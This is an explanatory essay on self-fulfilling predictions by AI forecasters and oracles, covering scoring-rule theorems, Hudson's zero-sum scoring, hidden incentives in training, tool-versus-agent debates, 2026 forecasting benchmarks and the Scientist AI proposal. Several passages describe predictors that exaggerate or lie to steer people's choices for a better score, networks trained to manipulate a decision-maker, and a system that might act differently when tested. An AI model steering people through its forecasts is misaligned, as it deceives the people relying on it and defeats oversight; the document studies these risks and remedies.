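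### A predictor that doesn't know itself

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, gave another reason not to expect deliberate steering. Current learning algorithms have no special awareness of themselves. If their data include facts about the algorithm, they learn patterns from those facts as they would from any others. A Predict-O-Matic's model of the world might therefore include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic without treating it differently from anything else.

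The post compares this with a stock analyst who is about to write that a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. The analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, and looks for a prediction that would still be true after people read it. A predictor would need an extra mechanism to make this check, and John_Maxwell saw no reason for one to appear by default. If the machine tried to predict its own next prediction in detail, it might simulate itself simulating itself without end, which would be useless but not necessarily dangerous.

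Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, doubted that a capable machine would stay so unaware of itself. Training favours simple models. A model that represents the Predict-O-Matic would contain both the machinery for making predictions and a description of that machinery, and using one copy for both would be simpler. John_Maxwell replied that we can expect two staplers to work the same way without thinking they are the same stapler. They didn't reach agreement, and argument alone probably can't settle the question because it is about what large models learn.

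Self-awareness may not matter much. In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy described a learner that does not model any effect of its predictions. If it predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time, and if it predicts B, then B always happens. The learner treats the chance of A as fixed, estimates it from past rounds, and predicts A at random with that probability. If it predicts each half the time, B happens in 50.5% of rounds, so it raises its estimate for B slightly and predicts B a little more often, until eventually it predicts only B.

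The learner comes to make whichever prediction fulfils itself more reliably more often. If B instead happened only 98% of the time after an announcement of "B", the learner would settle on announcing "A" in two rounds out of three. This looks like a preference for predictable outcomes, although the learner has no preferences.

A commenter called Bunthut won the prize John_Maxwell had offered for a clear account of how a machine without self-awareness could go wrong. In Bunthut's example, the machine has a theory about a metal box on somebody's desk, which is in fact the machine itself. According to the theory, the box always makes whichever self-fulfilling prediction will lead to the most paperclips. The owner asks how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. The answer depends on how carefully the owner protects the records, which depends on the box's prediction. The machine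 predicts that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, because people who distrust digital records use more paper and need more paperclips. That probability would be correct if announced, so the machine announces it. The machine doesn't have a goal of increasing paperclips, but its theory about the box comes true because the machine uses the theory to make its predictions.

A more ordinary theory would have a similar effect. In a follow-up later that year, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell suggested that the machine might simply have learned that some predictor is always right. Imagine that it forecasts by drafting a story about the future and revising the story until every part is plausible:

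1. An official is about to consult a rival forecaster with an excellent record, so a plausible story has to include the rival's forecast.
2. A story in which the rival turns out to be wrong is implausible, so the machine changes the rival's forecast to match the ending.
3. The official acts on the forecast, so the ending has to change as well.
4. The revisions stop when the forecast and the ending agree.

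The result is a fixed point. For event A from earlier, where forecasts of 80% and 30% are both accurate, the only stories left are those in which the rival announces one of these numbers. The order of the machine's revisions determines which one it ends up with. John_Maxwell admitted that this wouldn't always happen, because making one part of a story more plausible can make another part less so. But consistent stories are among the most plausible, so a good method of revision will tend to find them.

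The machine needs no model of itself for this, and the rival needn't be an AI. It could be a respected polling site, if the machine predicts that the site will be right and that people will act on what it publishes. A boundary based on the machine's goals or self-knowledge would therefore be too narrow. As a remedy, John_Maxwell proposes asking what would happen if people ignored the machine and any other "superpredictors", now or in the future. But someone would have to define "superpredictor", which brings back the original difficulty.

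Repeated questions can produce the same result if the machine learns each time how people responded to its last answer. Two machines with no information about themselves can also produce it if each receives the other's predictions, much like the two laboratories' oracles.

### What counts as training

The reply that training never rewards influence is most convincing for a system trained on a fixed set of old records. In the comments on John_Maxwell's first post, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that developers might instead have the machine forecast real events, wait for the outcomes and correct it afterwards. They might think of this as ordinary training, but the machine's forecasts would affect the data used to judge it. A training method that randomly changed the machine until its errors disappeared would probably find fixed points, given long enough. John_Maxwell, who had meant to discuss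 only training on fixed data, agreed that this was closer to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions.

Training can also include more than the step that adjusts a model's settings. In 2020 David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied what they called hidden incentives for auto-induced distributional shift, meaning incentives for a learning system to change the data it will receive later. For example, a recommendation system can look more accurate if it changes its users' tastes or drives away the users it serves badly. In one of their tests, an agent could accept a lower reward now to get a higher one in the next round. Training counted only the current reward, so the agent had no incentive to make this trade. But some agents learned to make it when the researchers added an outer layer of training, which replaced less successful agents with copies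 of more successful ones. The researchers could reduce the effect by moving agents between environments, so that agents didn't benefit from their own changes.

Companies apply this kind of selection whenever they compare products. Suppose a company runs two simple forecasters on many events like event A. One has learned to predict 80% and the other 30%, and the public's reaction to each prediction makes both accurate. Their expected squared errors are 0.16 and 0.21, so the company keeps the first. Neither forecaster has a goal, but the company ends up with the forecast that a score-maximising oracle would choose.

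Later work treats this selection as one of several ways that a predictor could come to steer. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four:

- The model searches through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score, either because developers designed it to or because it learned to.
- Something other than the training step selects among models, as in the work of Krueger and colleagues or in competition between companies.
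- The model learns only from historical data, but developers then use it where it can affect outcomes, and it carries on improving its score there by whatever means are available.
- Developers start building powerful models by a method that doesn't rely on small corrections to the settings.

A developer might be able to rule out selection by keeping careful records, but learned search and unexpected generalisation happen inside the model, so knowing how the training step works doesn't rule them out.

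### When accuracy is the goal

A predictor that pursues accuracy isn't necessarily a more reliable source of correct numbers than one that doesn't. The newspaper AI, for example, exaggerated the chance of a bank run, and Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this wasn't an unusual case.

Take a case where the forecast has only a moderate influence. The chance of an event is 60% if the forecaster announces 60%, and each further point in the forecast adds 0.4 points to it. The reaction function is

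f(p) = 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6),

and its only fixed point is 60%. The expected squared error of a forecast p, when the real chance is q, is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second how uncertain the outcome is.

| Forecast | Real chance | Error from being wrong | Error from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.2400 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | 0.2320 |

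The 80% forecast is wrong by 12 points but has the lowest total error of any forecast. Pushing the event towards certainty lowers the error by more than the exaggeration raises it.

The same trade-off explains the general result. If a forecaster moves the forecast a small amount d away from a fixed point, the penalty for inaccuracy grows with d², while the gain from a more certain outcome grows with d. When d is small enough, the gain is larger than the penalty, so a slight exaggeration improves the expected score. The exceptions are fixed points where the forecast has no influence on the outcome, or where shifting the outcome's probability a little makes no difference to how uncertain it is, as at 50% under the Brier score.

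Oesterheld and colleagues show that changing the scoring rule doesn't solve this. They consider any rule that makes honesty the single best policy in ordinary forecasting, and any fixed point that leaves some doubt about the outcome. For each such pair, they find a reaction function that has only that fixed point but under which a different forecast scores higher. If the reaction function is instead drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point is 0, unless that forecast assigns some outcome a probability of 0.

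If there are two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, designers can choose a scoring rule that keeps the best forecast as close to a fixed point as they like. But the stakes become absurd. In the paper's illustration, an expert might earn millions of dollars for forecasts near two-thirds and a few cents for forecasts near a half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a sufficiently strong guarantee has this flaw, and that no rule can give such a guarantee with three or more outcomes. If there are several fixed points, even a rule that works for two outcomes leaves the forecaster preferring some to others.

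In their simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random reaction functions, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the real probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. These were toy problems, so we can't infer from this figure how large the errors would be in practice.

As a remedy, Oesterheld and colleagues discuss going back to a predictor that treats the outcome as given. Under suitable conditions, such a predictor reaches a fixed point without choosing it for its score, so giving up the goal of accuracy can make forecasts more accurate. The forecasts can still do harm, because the predictor may settle on the fixed point where the bank fails.

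### Making predictors compete

Hudson, a co-author of that paper, later suggested keeping the goal and changing what counts as success. The idea starts from conditional predictions of what will happen if the person asking takes each possible action. These should stay correct when somebody acts on them, like the separate predictions for treated and untreated patients that medical researchers recommend.

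But the predictor can still influence which action people take. Hudson gives an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Someone wants a project to succeed and can choose plan 1, which has a 50% chance of success, or plan 2, which has a 25% chance. An honest predictor leads the person to choose plan 1 and gets an expected logarithmic score of −0.69. If the predictor falsely gives plan 1 a 20% chance but is honest about plan 2, the person chooses plan 2, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because plan 2's outcome is easier to predict. The lie about plan 1 doesn't lower the score because the person never tries that plan. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the person always picks the plan that looks best, no scoring rule for a single predictor can prevent this while treating all outcomes alike.

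A revised version of the paper, Hudson (2025), applies the problem to an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. Suppose some patients have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No single forecast is correct, because a forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The forecast with the best score is exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the extra care. Asking for conditional predictions doesn't help by itself, because a score-maximising predictor would report a 90% risk without the extra care and a falsely inflated, even higher risk with it.

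Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others. The payments always add up to zero. For each plan, the decision-maker believes the most favourable prediction, and then picks the best plan on that basis. With two predictors and the two plans above, this works as follows:

- If both are honest, the person chooses plan 1 and both predictors get zero.
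- If one says 20% for plan 1 and the other says 50%, the person believes the 50% and chooses plan 1. The liar's expected payment is −0.22 and the honest predictor's is +0.22.
- If both say 20%, the person chooses plan 2 and both get zero. But either could now gain 0.22 by telling the truth about plan 1, so the lie isn't stable.
- If one exaggerates and says 60% for plan 2, the person chooses plan 2 and the liar expects to lose about 0.25.

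A predictor no longer gains from choosing an easily predicted plan, because that raises the other predictor's score just as much. Hudson proves that whenever no predictor can gain by changing its report, the person takes the best action and all the reports about that action are honest. Reports about the other actions may be wrong, since nobody tests them. Among scoring rules that treat actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

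Hudson also tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing the decision-maker's choice, because that was the simplest way to create the problem there. Networks trained in the usual way became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, but their accuracy across all actions improved early and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker stopped getting better results. Under zero-sum training, accuracy and results both kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson took networks that had already learned to manipulate and paired two differing versions of a network in a zero-sum contest. This removed the behaviour faster and more completely than only ending the reward for it.

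The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Hudson names unequal information among predictors as the main theoretical limitation and the artificial setting as the main experimental one. If the list of actions isn't detailed enough, a predictor can still influence the choices it leaves out. For example, if a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor can forecast a poor meal so that the professor orders something cheap. The method also needs a decision-maker, because each prediction assumes a particular choice. A hospital has one, but in a bank run thousands of depositors react separately to the same newspaper forecast, and nobody could ask for a prediction for every combination of their decisions.

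The method is useful for defining an oracle because it doesn't depend on showing that a predictor has no goal. It assumes that the predictors pursue high scores and sets the scoring rules so that this does no harm.

### Checking for a goal

An inspector can sometimes establish that a predictor has a goal, but showing that it has none is much harder. Anyone reading the code for Hudson's experiments could see that it explicitly rewarded networks for the effects of their predictions on the decision-maker.

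A predictor's design may contain no procedure for comparing possible answers, but a large network can learn one in training, as the strategic cluster does in Demski's story. The training records may show that nobody rewarded the system for influencing outcomes. But if its forecasts never affected the recorded outcomes, an inspector can't use those records to tell whether it reports its beliefs or maximises its score. The inspector would also need to know what happened outside the training step, such as which versions the company discarded and whether it retrained the model on outcomes that the model had affected. Proponents of Scientist AI, a proposed design for a predictor without goals, argued in 2026 that a trained predictor need not be an agent. If they are right, a predictor without goals is possible, but somebody would still have to show that a particular system has none.

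Given the scoring-rule results, one could instead watch how the system behaves. When forecasts influence outcomes, a score-maximiser should tend to exaggerate, for example by announcing 80% when the real chance turns out to be 68%. But ordinary miscalibration can look the same. The scores in Wisconsin's schools were wrong by far more than 12 points without any motive to exaggerate. A capable system might also behave differently if it could tell someone was testing it.

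An inspector can be confident that Armstrong's averaging oracle has no goal, because all it does is take an average. The same is true of the hospital's table of survival rates and the bank's loan model with one adjustable number. All three can still produce self-fulfilling predictions. Defining oracles as predictors with goals would leave all three in the imagined world, where they would keep influencing outcomes. It would also give no reliable way to classify the large networks that the definition is mainly about.

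## Language models and AI forecasters

Language models are the hardest large networks to classify, and they are already in everyday use. The same model, with the same weights, can finish a paragraph, estimate the chance of a recession, or place a bet on one. Whether it only answers questions depends on what people have connected it to.

### Predicting text about an event

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers show it an enormous collection of documents, and at each point it gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next. Researchers call a model with only this training "pretrained", and it is a predictor of text in the strictest sense.

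Predicting text well takes some knowledge of the world. Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that a very capable model could only imitate one author at a time, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. They compare the training data to the view from a camera, where the camera is the whole process by which people write about something and post it online, and developers collect and filter it. A model can predict a camera's pictures perfectly and still leave people with the wrong idea of what is in the room. In an example that Hubinger and colleagues borrow from earlier work, a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, so the picture looks as if the diamond were still there.

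Text can give a distorted view of how often things happen, even if nobody is trying to mislead. Suppose one of 100 banks has a run this year, and news outlets publish 50 stories about its depositors and one about the depositors of each of the other 99 banks. About 34% of the stories then describe a run, so a model continuing a story that begins "Depositors at the bank" should give a run about that probability. That is correct for the stories, but it is far too high as a forecast for a bank, because only 1% of the banks have a run.

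Dates cause another problem, because all the training text comes from the past and the model has to work out from context when each piece was written. Hubinger and colleagues think it is unclear whether such a model can predict text from later dates. If someone prompts the model with a headline dated 2031, the only texts with that date in the training data are forecasts, plans and fiction, so the model may well continue with more fiction.

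A pretrained model is therefore not yet a forecaster of events. It isn't much of an oracle either, since it doesn't reliably answer questions. Asked about chip prices, it might produce four more questions, as if writing a survey. Its predictions can still come true because somebody uses them. If a journalist publishes an article that the model finished, the text it predicted now exists. This is like Harel's scholar, whose prediction about a group of journals was correct only because one of them published it.

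### From text to probabilities

With further training, a pretrained model learns to answer questions. Companies then build a forecaster by adding a scaffold, a program that takes the model through lengthy research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes how the blogger Scott Alexander tried a forecaster from the company FutureSearch in July 2026. He asked it for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had read 16 websites and started three subagents, which are extra AI processes that each work on part of a task. After five minutes it answered 7% and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

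Another company, Cassi AI, has a system that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters what it finds. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines the reasoning and gives the final figure.

Forecasting fits the usual definition of an oracle better than any other use of a language model. Somebody asks a question, gets a number and decides what to do about it. But the system also runs searches, opens web pages and starts other programs. Nearly all the leading forecasters of 2026 need fresh information, so a strict reading of the definition could exclude them. A workable definition has to permit some actions that help find the answer, and somebody has to decide which ones. Reading a public web page is harmless. Emailing an official to ask about a planned policy might change the policy, and buying shares to see how the market responds affects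 the price.

### Displaying a plan and carrying it out

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the difference between answering and acting. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting what he called "tool" AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints this part of his critique.

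His main example was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each one for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs with the same first step but different second steps:

1. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the data they have.
2. The tool explains the result to the user, whereas the agent carries out the action.

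Karnofsky didn't consider a tool to be an oracle. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was a system with goals, and people either confined it or carefully designed it so that its goal would be to give helpful answers. A tool has no goals, so it has no reason to deceive anyone. It also treats its data as fixed, or at most has a short list of safe actions for collecting more.

Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He classed a tool AI as one kind of oracle, a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". He pointed out that a planner can't check every possible plan, and that its suggestion depends partly on which plans its search method finds easily. When several forecasts would each come true, a detail of the search could therefore determine which one people see.

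Yudkowsky's other objection was to the display step. People can understand a route on a map, but the full reason for a chess computer's move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A system that recommends a cure for cancer would likewise have to select what to tell its users. If it selects the explanation that will make their beliefs most accurate, it is already choosing its words for their effect on people. He repeated an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system, which can only display text, replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the forecast was accurate.

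Karnofsky could reply that this system isn't a tool, because its display step is also directed at a goal. That reply would fit his definition but make it hard to apply to a language model. He based his argument on programs whose programmers can separate the calculation from what happens next. The programmers of a scaffold can do this in one respect, by deciding whether the system may place trades. Inside the network, though, no programmer wrote separate steps for working out the answer and choosing its wording.

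A route planner can also affect traffic without deceiving anyone. Suppose 2,000 drivers can choose between a main road that always takes 25 minutes and a back road that takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. If 100 drivers use the planner and it sends them down the back road, they arrive in 11 minutes. If all 2,000 use the same program and follow the same advice, the back road takes 30 minutes, 5 minutes longer than the main road.

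Karnofsky's distinction helps identify systems that might have a motive to manipulate people, but it doesn't separate predictors that influence the world from those that don't. Someone who wanted to know what traffic would be like without predictors would have to exclude Google Maps, however they classified it.

### The same forecast with an order attached

A forecaster needs only a few more instructions to become a trader. For instance, its scaffold could compare a forecast of 7% with a market price of 12 cents and sell the contract. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That system doesn't meet the usual definition of an oracle because it trades, though its forecasts might be the same if it only printed them.

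| Use of the model | Output | Does it only answer questions? | How a prediction could affect the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing text | The next words of a document | It takes no action, but may not answer either | Somebody publishes the text or believes it |
| Forecasting | A probability, usually with reasons | Yes, apart from its research | People act on the forecast |
| Trading | Buy and sell orders | No | The orders move the price, and people react to the price |

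By the usual definition, the model is no longer part of an oracle in the third use. But the extra instructions can also be in a separate program written by someone else. For example, an investor could write a short program that buys a contract whenever a published AI forecast is five points above the market price. The forecaster would still only answer questions, but its answers would cause trades that no person had considered. Even requiring a person's approval makes little difference if the person always gives it. A commenter under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* joked about a tool that works out how to achieve peace on earth and then asks the user to press Enter.

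"Oracle" is therefore a better label for a way of using a model than for the model itself. If an imagined world lacks only the forecasting service, anyone who wants a forecast can still ask the language model for one. A world where oracles can't exist, which is what Hudson and Treutlein wanted, would have to exclude every model that could make good forecasts if asked, including models that people currently use only to write code.

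### How accurate AI forecasters were by December 2026

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones. Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots answer the same questions as a team of professional forecasters it selects for their excellent records. In the latest result, which Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the ten professionals, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935).

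For a yes-or-no question, this score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals, respectively, gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The last column below converts each average score into a single forecast.

| Season | Bots' average score | If the professionals gave the outcome 60%, the bots gave it |
|---|---|---|
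| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons but in neither 2026 season. They still have an edge as individuals. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and they took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

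ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments. Its operator, the Forecasting Research Institute, announced in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction platforms, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

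But the superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new forecasts in autumn 2026. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch objects that the AI systems are answering completely different questions. Hatch writes for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that language models haven't matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients, although the sample is small. The objection about old forecasts doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where both teams forecast the same questions at about the same time.

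Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and AI systems. One from the company Preseen came third in the spring of 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI forecasters equal human ones.

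Evidence that AI beats markets is less systematic and comes mostly from people who sell AI forecasts. Besides the Kalshi story, Alexander heard from a company that said it was beating the stock market by 25%. He believed it, but acknowledged that luck could explain such a result.

Much of a forecaster's skill can come from the scaffold. Alexander cites a Metaculus estimate that good scaffolding improves forecasting as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models, and some people in the field told him this was too low. An inspector who tested only the model could therefore underestimate how well a forecaster built from it could perform.

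### Many users, one model

Averaging many people's forecasts usually works well because they make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Say that each of n forecasters has a typical error of s points, and that the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r. The typical error of their average is then

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n).

If 100 forecasters are each typically off by 10 points, their average is typically off by only 1 point when their errors are uncorrelated. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by about 9 points, which is barely better than a single forecaster.

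Forecasts can influence an outcome more strongly when many people rely on the same model. If a bank's depositors consult a hundred advisers who make unrelated mistakes, some will be too worried about a run and others too relaxed. If they all consult the same model and it overestimates the danger, they may all try to withdraw their money at once.

AI forecasters have a lot in common. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, surveyed the people who built bots for the spring tournament. The ten highest-ranked bots in the survey all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 for their final predictions, and nine used GPT-5.4.

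Good forecasters should often agree, so similar answers aren't always a sign of shared mistakes. When Alexander put his question about respiratory infections to Preseen's system, it returned 8.8%, close to FutureSearch's 7%. Both figures fall within the 5% to 10% range that a human superforecaster gave, so both systems may have been right.

Forecasts of the 2026 football World Cup are more informative because the outcomes are known. Before each of the 104 matches, researchers asked six leading language models with web search to predict what would happen. The models usually picked the bookmakers' favourite, and on average they got 63.9% of the match results right, about the same as if they had always picked the favourite. They agreed with one another much more often than they were correct, and taking a majority vote didn't improve their accuracy.

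If an oracle has to describe the world without itself, these similarities make it unclear what "itself" covers. It could mean any of the following:

- the answer it is currently writing
- every copy of the same model, including those inside other companies' products
- all the models from the same developer
- models from other developers that learned from much the same text

Leaving out a single answer would change almost nothing, because other people can ask the same model and get a very similar one. If two newspapers publish forecasts from the same model, removing the forecast from one leaves it in the other, whereas removing one of two analysts who disagree would change what the public reads. Erasing answers has the same weakness here as it did with the two laboratories. Even a shared draw would be hard to organise, because thousands of people may ask a popular model the same question in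 different words.

AI forecasts also influence human forecasters. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. Removing language models from the world would therefore change these experts' forecasts too.

Markets can also influence AI forecasts. Good Judgment argues that an AI system that relies on market data "will move when the market moves", and contrasts this with superforecasters who barely changed their forecasts when the US Federal Reserve gave no real signal. Good Judgment is a competitor, but the World Cup models' preference for bookmakers' favourites fits its general point. A rumour that raises the market price also raises the AI's forecast, and if traders rely on that forecast, the rise encourages more people to buy. The price and the forecast then seem to confirm each other, although both come from the same rumour.

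### Effects on prices and decisions

Forecasting tournaments measure accuracy and don't show whether anyone acts on the forecasts. Metaculus tries to prevent one kind of influence by hiding the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them.

The Kalshi story is some evidence that AI forecasts move prices, although it is only one founder's account. The founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat his success because his system had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs were now competing for the rest. If so, the systems' trades have presumably moved prices on Kalshi, since the price of an underpriced contract rises as traders buy it. This would be an effect of trading on forecasts, not of publishing them, and it doesn't mean that the trades changed any of the events people were betting on.

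Published AI forecasts are becoming easier for the public to find. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows forecasts and reasoning from three AI companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, next to forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community. Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, so its readers may include people who can affect the events being forecast. Publication alone doesn't show that the forecasts changed any of these people's plans.

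In the one decision that Astral Codex Ten describes in detail, the forecasts had no effect. Alexander asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, with a technical method for checking that both sides complied. FutureSearch's system estimated 1% and Preseen's estimated 2.2%. The movement Alexander belongs to had put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty. The figures worried him, but he didn't give up, because he thought AI forecasters were probably not good at this kind of question. If the movement's donors had trusted the forecasts and stopped giving, a treaty would have become less likely, making the forecasts partly self-fulfilling.

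## Scientist AI: a definition by training and by answer rule

Nobody can reliably inspect a large network for goals, so another approach is to specify how developers must train it, in the hope that it never acquires any. The most developed attempt is Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed in 2025 as an alternative to AI agents. It was intended to help scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and make it safer to build more capable AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads its development at his nonprofit, LawZero.

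In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues treat agency as a combination of three things, each a matter of degree: what a system can do, how strongly it prefers some outcomes to others, and how intelligent it is. What a system can do ranges from displaying a weight, for a scale, to sending emails and running code, for a language model with internet access. They want a system with great intelligence, few ways to act and no preferences. The usual definition of an oracle restricts only how a system can act. The definition of Scientist AI also requires that the system have no preferences, which its designers try to achieve through the training data and the training signal.

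### Separating what is true from what people say

People write to persuade, entertain or deceive, and a language model that predicts their text well may pick up their aims too. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio about the programme, describes the alternative as asking what is probably true instead of what a human would say next.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would first rewrite the training data so that every record is one of two kinds:

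- **Factual observation:** a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement.
- **Communication act:** a record that a particular source said something, with the date and place.

If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the record is only that the website made the claim, which is true even though the claim itself is false. The predictor has to estimate the probability of the claim itself from the rest of the data. Users ask about the claim in the form reserved for facts. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that filling the internet with flat-Earth pages would give such a system more information about the people who write them, without necessarily changing its estimate of whether the Earth is flat.

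Rewriting the data this way should also help with the earlier example of 100 banks, where only one bank had a run but 34% of the news stories about depositors described it. A model that predicts text should learn the 34%. In the rewritten data, those stories are 50 communication acts with a single cause, so a predictor trained on that data should answer about 1% when asked whether a given bank had a run.

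Nobody has built the whole system yet. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting has to achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. They also wouldn't start from an existing language model, so developers couldn't convert one. Outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all text would count as communication acts, which leaves few verified facts to learn from in a field like politics. The researchers expect the predictor to work in such fields anyway, because facts are usually the simplest explanation for what many different people say, but they present this as an assumption that experiments should test.

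### No reward for effects

Scientist AI is trained to match the Bayesian posterior. Every possible explanation of the world gets a starting probability, higher for shorter explanations, which is then adjusted according to how well the explanation accounts for the data. Predictions average over all the explanations, weighted by their probabilities. The starting probabilities and data determine a single posterior, so they would also fully determine the answers of a predictor that matched it perfectly. No computer can calculate the posterior exactly, so a neural network has to approximate it.

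Bengio and colleagues also forbid developers to reward, penalise or select a version of the predictor because of what its answers cause, are expected to cause or might ideally cause. The ban covers choosing between finished versions as well as adjusting one during training. Under this rule, the company in the earlier example could not have kept the forecaster that gave event A an 80% chance over the one that gave it 30%, because the forecasts had caused the outcomes that the company used to compare them.

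This differs from consequence-blindness because the predictor can forecast the effects of its answers but is never rewarded for them. Developers may also add records of those effects to later training data. Retraining on such records led the bank's loan model to a self-fulfilling forecast. Scientist AI should be less vulnerable to this because it treats a published forecast as one of the causes of what follows, but that depends on how well it learns to separate the forecast's effect from those of other causes.

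Bengio and colleagues express the condition formally as a symmetry, which they call consequence invariance. In their example, a marker moves left or right along a line, one step at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals whatever probability the predictor announces, as long as it is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could steer the marker to +10 by announcing 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it was to the right, and all its forecasts would still be accurate.

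Consequence invariance rules this out. Nothing in the data distinguishes left from right, so forecasts on either side of zero have to mirror each other. A predictor that forecasts 75% at +5 has to forecast 25% at −5, but one steering towards +10 forecasts 75% at both. But a predictor that pulls the marker towards zero from both sides satisfies the condition, because its forecasts do mirror each other. The condition therefore prevents steering towards some outcomes but not others.

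The formal symmetry also applies to the training process, not the finished predictor, which will make uneven errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to check from a system's behaviour. An inspector could read the training code and confirm that it contains no explicit reward for effects, which is easier than finding a goal inside the network. They haven't yet worked out exactly how this informal check relates to the formal symmetry.

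### Who chooses between accurate forecasts

The predictor estimates what would happen after each possible answer. The question Fornasiere and colleagues pose is roughly how likely the event would be if the predictor answered q, even though it may give a different answer. Asking this for many values of q gives the reaction function. A scaffold around the predictor then searches for a fixed point to publish. If there isn't one, it can publish the forecast that comes closest to being one.

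If there are several fixed points, the scaffold has to choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues allow it to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of harm. Under that rule, it would publish 10% for the bank-run curve, which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the prediction that "commits the least about the future." If that means the most uncertain one, the scaffold would choose 30% over 80% for event A, whether A was a cure or a war, while a score-maximiser would choose 80%.

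Both rules affect what happens in the world. Scientist AI moves the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts out of the network and into code that people can read.

The scaffold also has a guardrail. Before publishing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would increase the risk of a specified harm compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. It measures risk in log-odds, which for a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the limit is 1, and the chance of a bank run is 10% if the system gives no answer and 90% if it publishes a forecast of 90%. The log-odds would rise from about −2.2 to +2.2, an increase of about 4.4, so the guardrail would block the forecast.

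### The safety theorem

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so it would let dangerous answers through if training happened to produce a predictor that consistently underestimated some harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, its answers would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit over the whole period of use.
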